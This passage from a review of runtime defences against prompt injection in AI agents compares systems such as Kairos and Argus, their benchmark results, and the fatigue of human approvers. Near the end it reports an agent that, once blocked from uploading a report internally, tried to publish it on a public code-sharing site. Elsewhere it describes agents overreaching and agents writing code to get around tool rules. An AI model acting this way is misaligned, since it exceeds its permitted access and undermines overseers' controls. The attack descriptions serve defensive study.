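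Inheritance alone can't decide the auditor's case, because a legitimate file of totals is also derived from the invoice rows. The monitor has to track what the agent did with the rows. Hossain and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for unfamiliar tools or ambiguous restrictions.

### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

A fixed plan doesn't ensure that the data passing through it is true, which is why many of Choi and colleagues' data attacks got past fixed plans. The agent may not even need to take an action to cause harm. If it gives an employee a false summary of a ticket, the employee may issue the wrong refund, and rules about the agent's tool calls don't apply to what the employee does.

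An agent also can't fully plan some tasks in advance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. A plan can include that branch, but the email's author decides whether the agent takes it and what the calendar entry contains.

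Other tasks need steps that nobody foresaw. An employee might ask the support agent to resolve a ticket that turns out to be about two accounts in the same customer's name. An agent that planned before reading the ticket would have no step for merging them. Existing systems usually handle such cases by asking the user, which is only as reliable as the user's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues know of no principled way to tell which of these tasks a developer can secure, and they call this the deepest open problem in the area.

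Enforcement outside the model can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed none, and Progent, which checks tool calls against permissions a model derives from the request, completed 6.7% with GPT-4o. ROPE also works outside the model but lets the agent choose its next step after reading. It completed 45.0%, compared with 53.3% for the same model without a defence. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from deciding too much in advance, which outside enforcement doesn't always require.

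### What a script does after the check

A check on tool calls can inspect an agent's request to run a script, but not what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script, where approving the command authorises whatever code the script contains. In Kaptein and colleagues' terms, the whole script is one deterministic step. An agent that writes code can also write its own function for sending email, which would bypass the email tool and every rule attached to it.

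A company can avoid this problem by not letting the agent run code if, like the support agent, it doesn't need to. Coding agents do need to, so their developers can instead put the check in the operating system, where tool calls and scripts both appear as file changes and network requests.

#### Kairos

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent inside a small virtual machine and inspects everything that leaves it. The company writes a policy that names trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. KAIROS releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data. It refuses anything the policy forbids outright and holds everything else.

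While Kairos holds an action, the agent continues with a temporary copy of its files or a placeholder reply. A reviewer (a language model in the tests) decides on the action later, when there is more evidence. In the paper's example, an online guide leads an agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves code. Many projects use such scripts, so Kairos holds the installation. The script then tries to send out a private key, which the policy refuses. The reviewer discards the script based on this evidence, which was not available at installation.

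The table gives results on three benchmarks. Attack success is the share of test scenarios in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last two columns give utility without an attack. AutoDojo revises its attacks in response to the defence.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Kairos | Utility, no defence | Utility, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
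| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, a small fraction of the time a model takes to respond. The reviewer increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

These are good results, but they don't show how well Kairos handles scripts. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Kairos had no real boundary to monitor. Hempel and colleagues gave it the tool name and arguments of each simulated call, which is more information than it would have in use. The attack figures therefore measure how well the policy and the reviewer work. Hempel and colleagues also point out that none of these benchmarks includes an attack made up of individually legitimate steps, as in the auditor's case.

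Held actions can also accumulate. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack with Kairos and 55.5% without it, because later steps often depended on an action Kairos was still holding.

#### The kernel-layer defence

Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested real commands in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. Their system, Argus, works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file or a connection. Argus derives permissions from what the user typed and pauses risky operations that those permissions don't cover. A separate model judges the unclear ones. If Argus rejects an operation, it ends only the process responsible, so the agent can try another way.

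The researchers built a benchmark with 126 attack scenarios and 43 ordinary ones and ran each scenario five times. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one run, and an ordinary run as a false alarm if Argus reported a violation.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Argus | False alarms | Utility, no defence | Utility, Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
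| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

Kashyap and colleagues report that Argus lowered attack success by 28.6 points on average and utility by 0.7. With Argus on, 74.1% of attacks failed, but that figure includes attacks the models refused on their own. Attaching Argus to an agent took 21.2 milliseconds, not counting any time the agent later spends waiting for a verdict.

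Argus did best against attacks that ran unusual commands or sent out passwords and keys. When the injected text arrived in files, search results or web pages, attacks on every model except Opus still succeeded in 53–80% of scenarios. Those attacks used operations that also occur in normal work, such as reading a file or requesting a page. Moving the check to the kernel reveals what a script does, but the check still can't distinguish between two runs that perform the same operations. Argus doesn't guarantee protection against an attack that uses only authorised operations, such as writing false content into a file the user asked the agent to edit.

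Lower-level checks also lose some of the meaning of an action. A tool-level rule can cap refunds at the price of the order. The same refund reaches the boundary of the virtual machine as a request to the payment service, which the software there has to interpret. Hempel and colleagues therefore see the two kinds of check as complementary. A company that lets its agent both run code and issue refunds probably needs both.

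### Small scores that add up

The score of 0.65 for ten rules that each return 0.1 comes from 1 − 0.9¹⁰, which is right only if the risks are independent. The true probability of a violation could be as low as 0.1, if all ten rules respond to the same risk, or as high as 1, if the ten risks never occur together. In general, the individual scores establish only that

max πⱼ ≤ probability of at least one violation ≤ min(1, Σ πⱼ)

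When a company adds rules, its software can start blocking actions that no single rule would have stopped. Suppose the software blocks any action that scores above 0.5. If six rules each score an action at 0.1, the combined score is 0.47 and the action passes. A seventh rule at 0.1 raises the combined score to 0.52, and the software blocks the action. Kaptein and colleagues recommend testing each new rule on recorded tasks before letting it block anything.

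The individual scores also can't yet be checked for calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the actions that receive 0.7 are violations. Checking this requires many recorded runs in which someone has labeled the violations, and not enough of these exist yet. The platform that Kaptein and colleagues describe therefore treats its scores as a measure of seriousness rather than as probabilities. A company can still adjust its threshold by trial and error, but it can't use the scores to calculate how many violations remain.

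Most of the rules a company needs don't have these difficulties because they return only 0 or 1. The method also assumes that the agent isn't planning a path that keeps every score low. Kaptein and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile.

### Delegation

Suppose the support agent has a sub-agent read the ticket and the account record, and the sub-agent reports an address for the reply. The address may come from the company's account record or from the stranger's ticket. The system can't apply a rule about origins unless the address keeps a label showing which source it came from.

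Software can pass the labels along, as Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of CaMeL does, but only if every agent runs under the same system. Another company's agent may not provide any labels. Argus monitors the programs that descend from a single agent, so it can't connect the behaviour of agents that run separately and exchange messages.

Kaptein and colleagues propose that a sub-agent pass back at least the highest sensitivity of the data it read and any barriers that apply, such as the one between a bank's advisers and its traders. This would flag the report to the first agent's rules as possibly containing account data, but would not show which sentence came from the ticket. They leave open whether a sub-agent's violations should count towards the first agent's score. Their platform's shared record also takes a moment to reach every agent and may miss a violation when many agents act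 at once.

A cautious company could treat the sub-agent's whole report as untrusted. Hempel and colleagues considered a similar rule for single agents, in which every action inherits the labels of everything the agent has read. They concluded that Kairos would then have to hold nearly every action after the agent first read untrusted text. Kairos instead checks for exact matches between the values in an action and those from trusted sources, ignoring only differences in spacing and capitalisation. It therefore fails to recognise a trusted value that the agent has rewritten, and it accepts a value from an attacker that is identical to a trusted one.

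Labels can also be wrong from the start. Most systems trust whatever the user types, so if a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, they give the email the user's authority. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to assign the first label.

### Asking a person

When enforcement software can't decide whether to allow an action, it often asks the user. Kaptein and colleagues see three problems with relying on this. Agents can generate more requests than people can review, the execution path may already contain a violation when the request arrives, and an attacker can lead the agent to the request through steps that each look harmless.

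Users refuse dangerous requests less often after they have already answered many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

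Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing these requests with its own check. The testers also knew that the code wasn't theirs, and people may be more careful with their own. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. The automated check relies on a model's judgement and can also fail. It missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an outside company, designed to defeat it.

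Hossain and colleagues studied the effect of context. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval screen and had each person judge six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
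| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More context clearly helped reviewers, though they took about twice as long. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because reviewing was their only job and half the requests were unsafe. A user who sees one dangerous request among hundreds has less reason to look closely, so Anthropic's setting is closer to everyday use.

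An agent can ask for approval less often if users set standing rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions without any attacker. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Compared with people who judged every action, this group saw fewer requests (10.9 on average instead of 18), but the share of overreach it blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower.

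The standing rules caused little of this. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask," which sent most decisions back to them. Users personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions to run without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* raises the concern that people who click through approval requests create an illusion of oversight, and adds that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

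A company can require human approval only for a few serious actions and show the reviewer where the data came from. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions, which suggests they read plans more carefully. But a user who approves a plan before the agent reads any untrusted content can't judge what that content will change.

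### What the checks cost in completed work

Blocking actions can prevent an agent from finishing its task, but it can also help. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an agent that handles bookings for a simulated airline. The airline's software carries out any properly formatted request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the agent left the records wrong without triggering an error message.

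The researchers added four fixed checks that read the booking before the agent could change it. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many runs. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. A forbidden cancellation would have ruined the task, so blocking it gave the agent another chance. The message explaining the block may also have helped.

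Nearly all the correct blocks came from one check, which blocked 161 cancellations and was right every time. A check on baggage allowances was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. On one task, the agent kept running into the same block and never finished. The checks didn't help in a simulated shop whose software already enforced its own rules. The tests provide little evidence about injection, because most of the violations were the agent's own mistakes.

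The cancellation check worked so well because the booking record contains everything needed to apply the rule. A rule about where information came from is harder to apply, because a customer's genuine new address and a stranger's address can arrive in the same kind of ticket. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every action it would otherwise have held, attack success barely changed, but utility on AgentDojo fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. In the same tests, CaMeL completed 38.0% of tasks, far fewer than in some earlier evaluations, probably partly because there was no user to approve actions it had blocked.

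Narisetty and colleagues tested a defence outside the model against an adaptive attacker. It held, but only on one small model, and stronger attacks remain untested. The defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls. A company might accept that for payments but not for routine questions. Keeping an agent in a restricted environment also takes staff time, since someone has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic.

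A blocked agent may also look for another route, and the new one can be worse. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt. Developers therefore limit how long an agent can keep trying. Argus ends the session after ten blocks by default. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but that user has probably approved nearly every earlier request.
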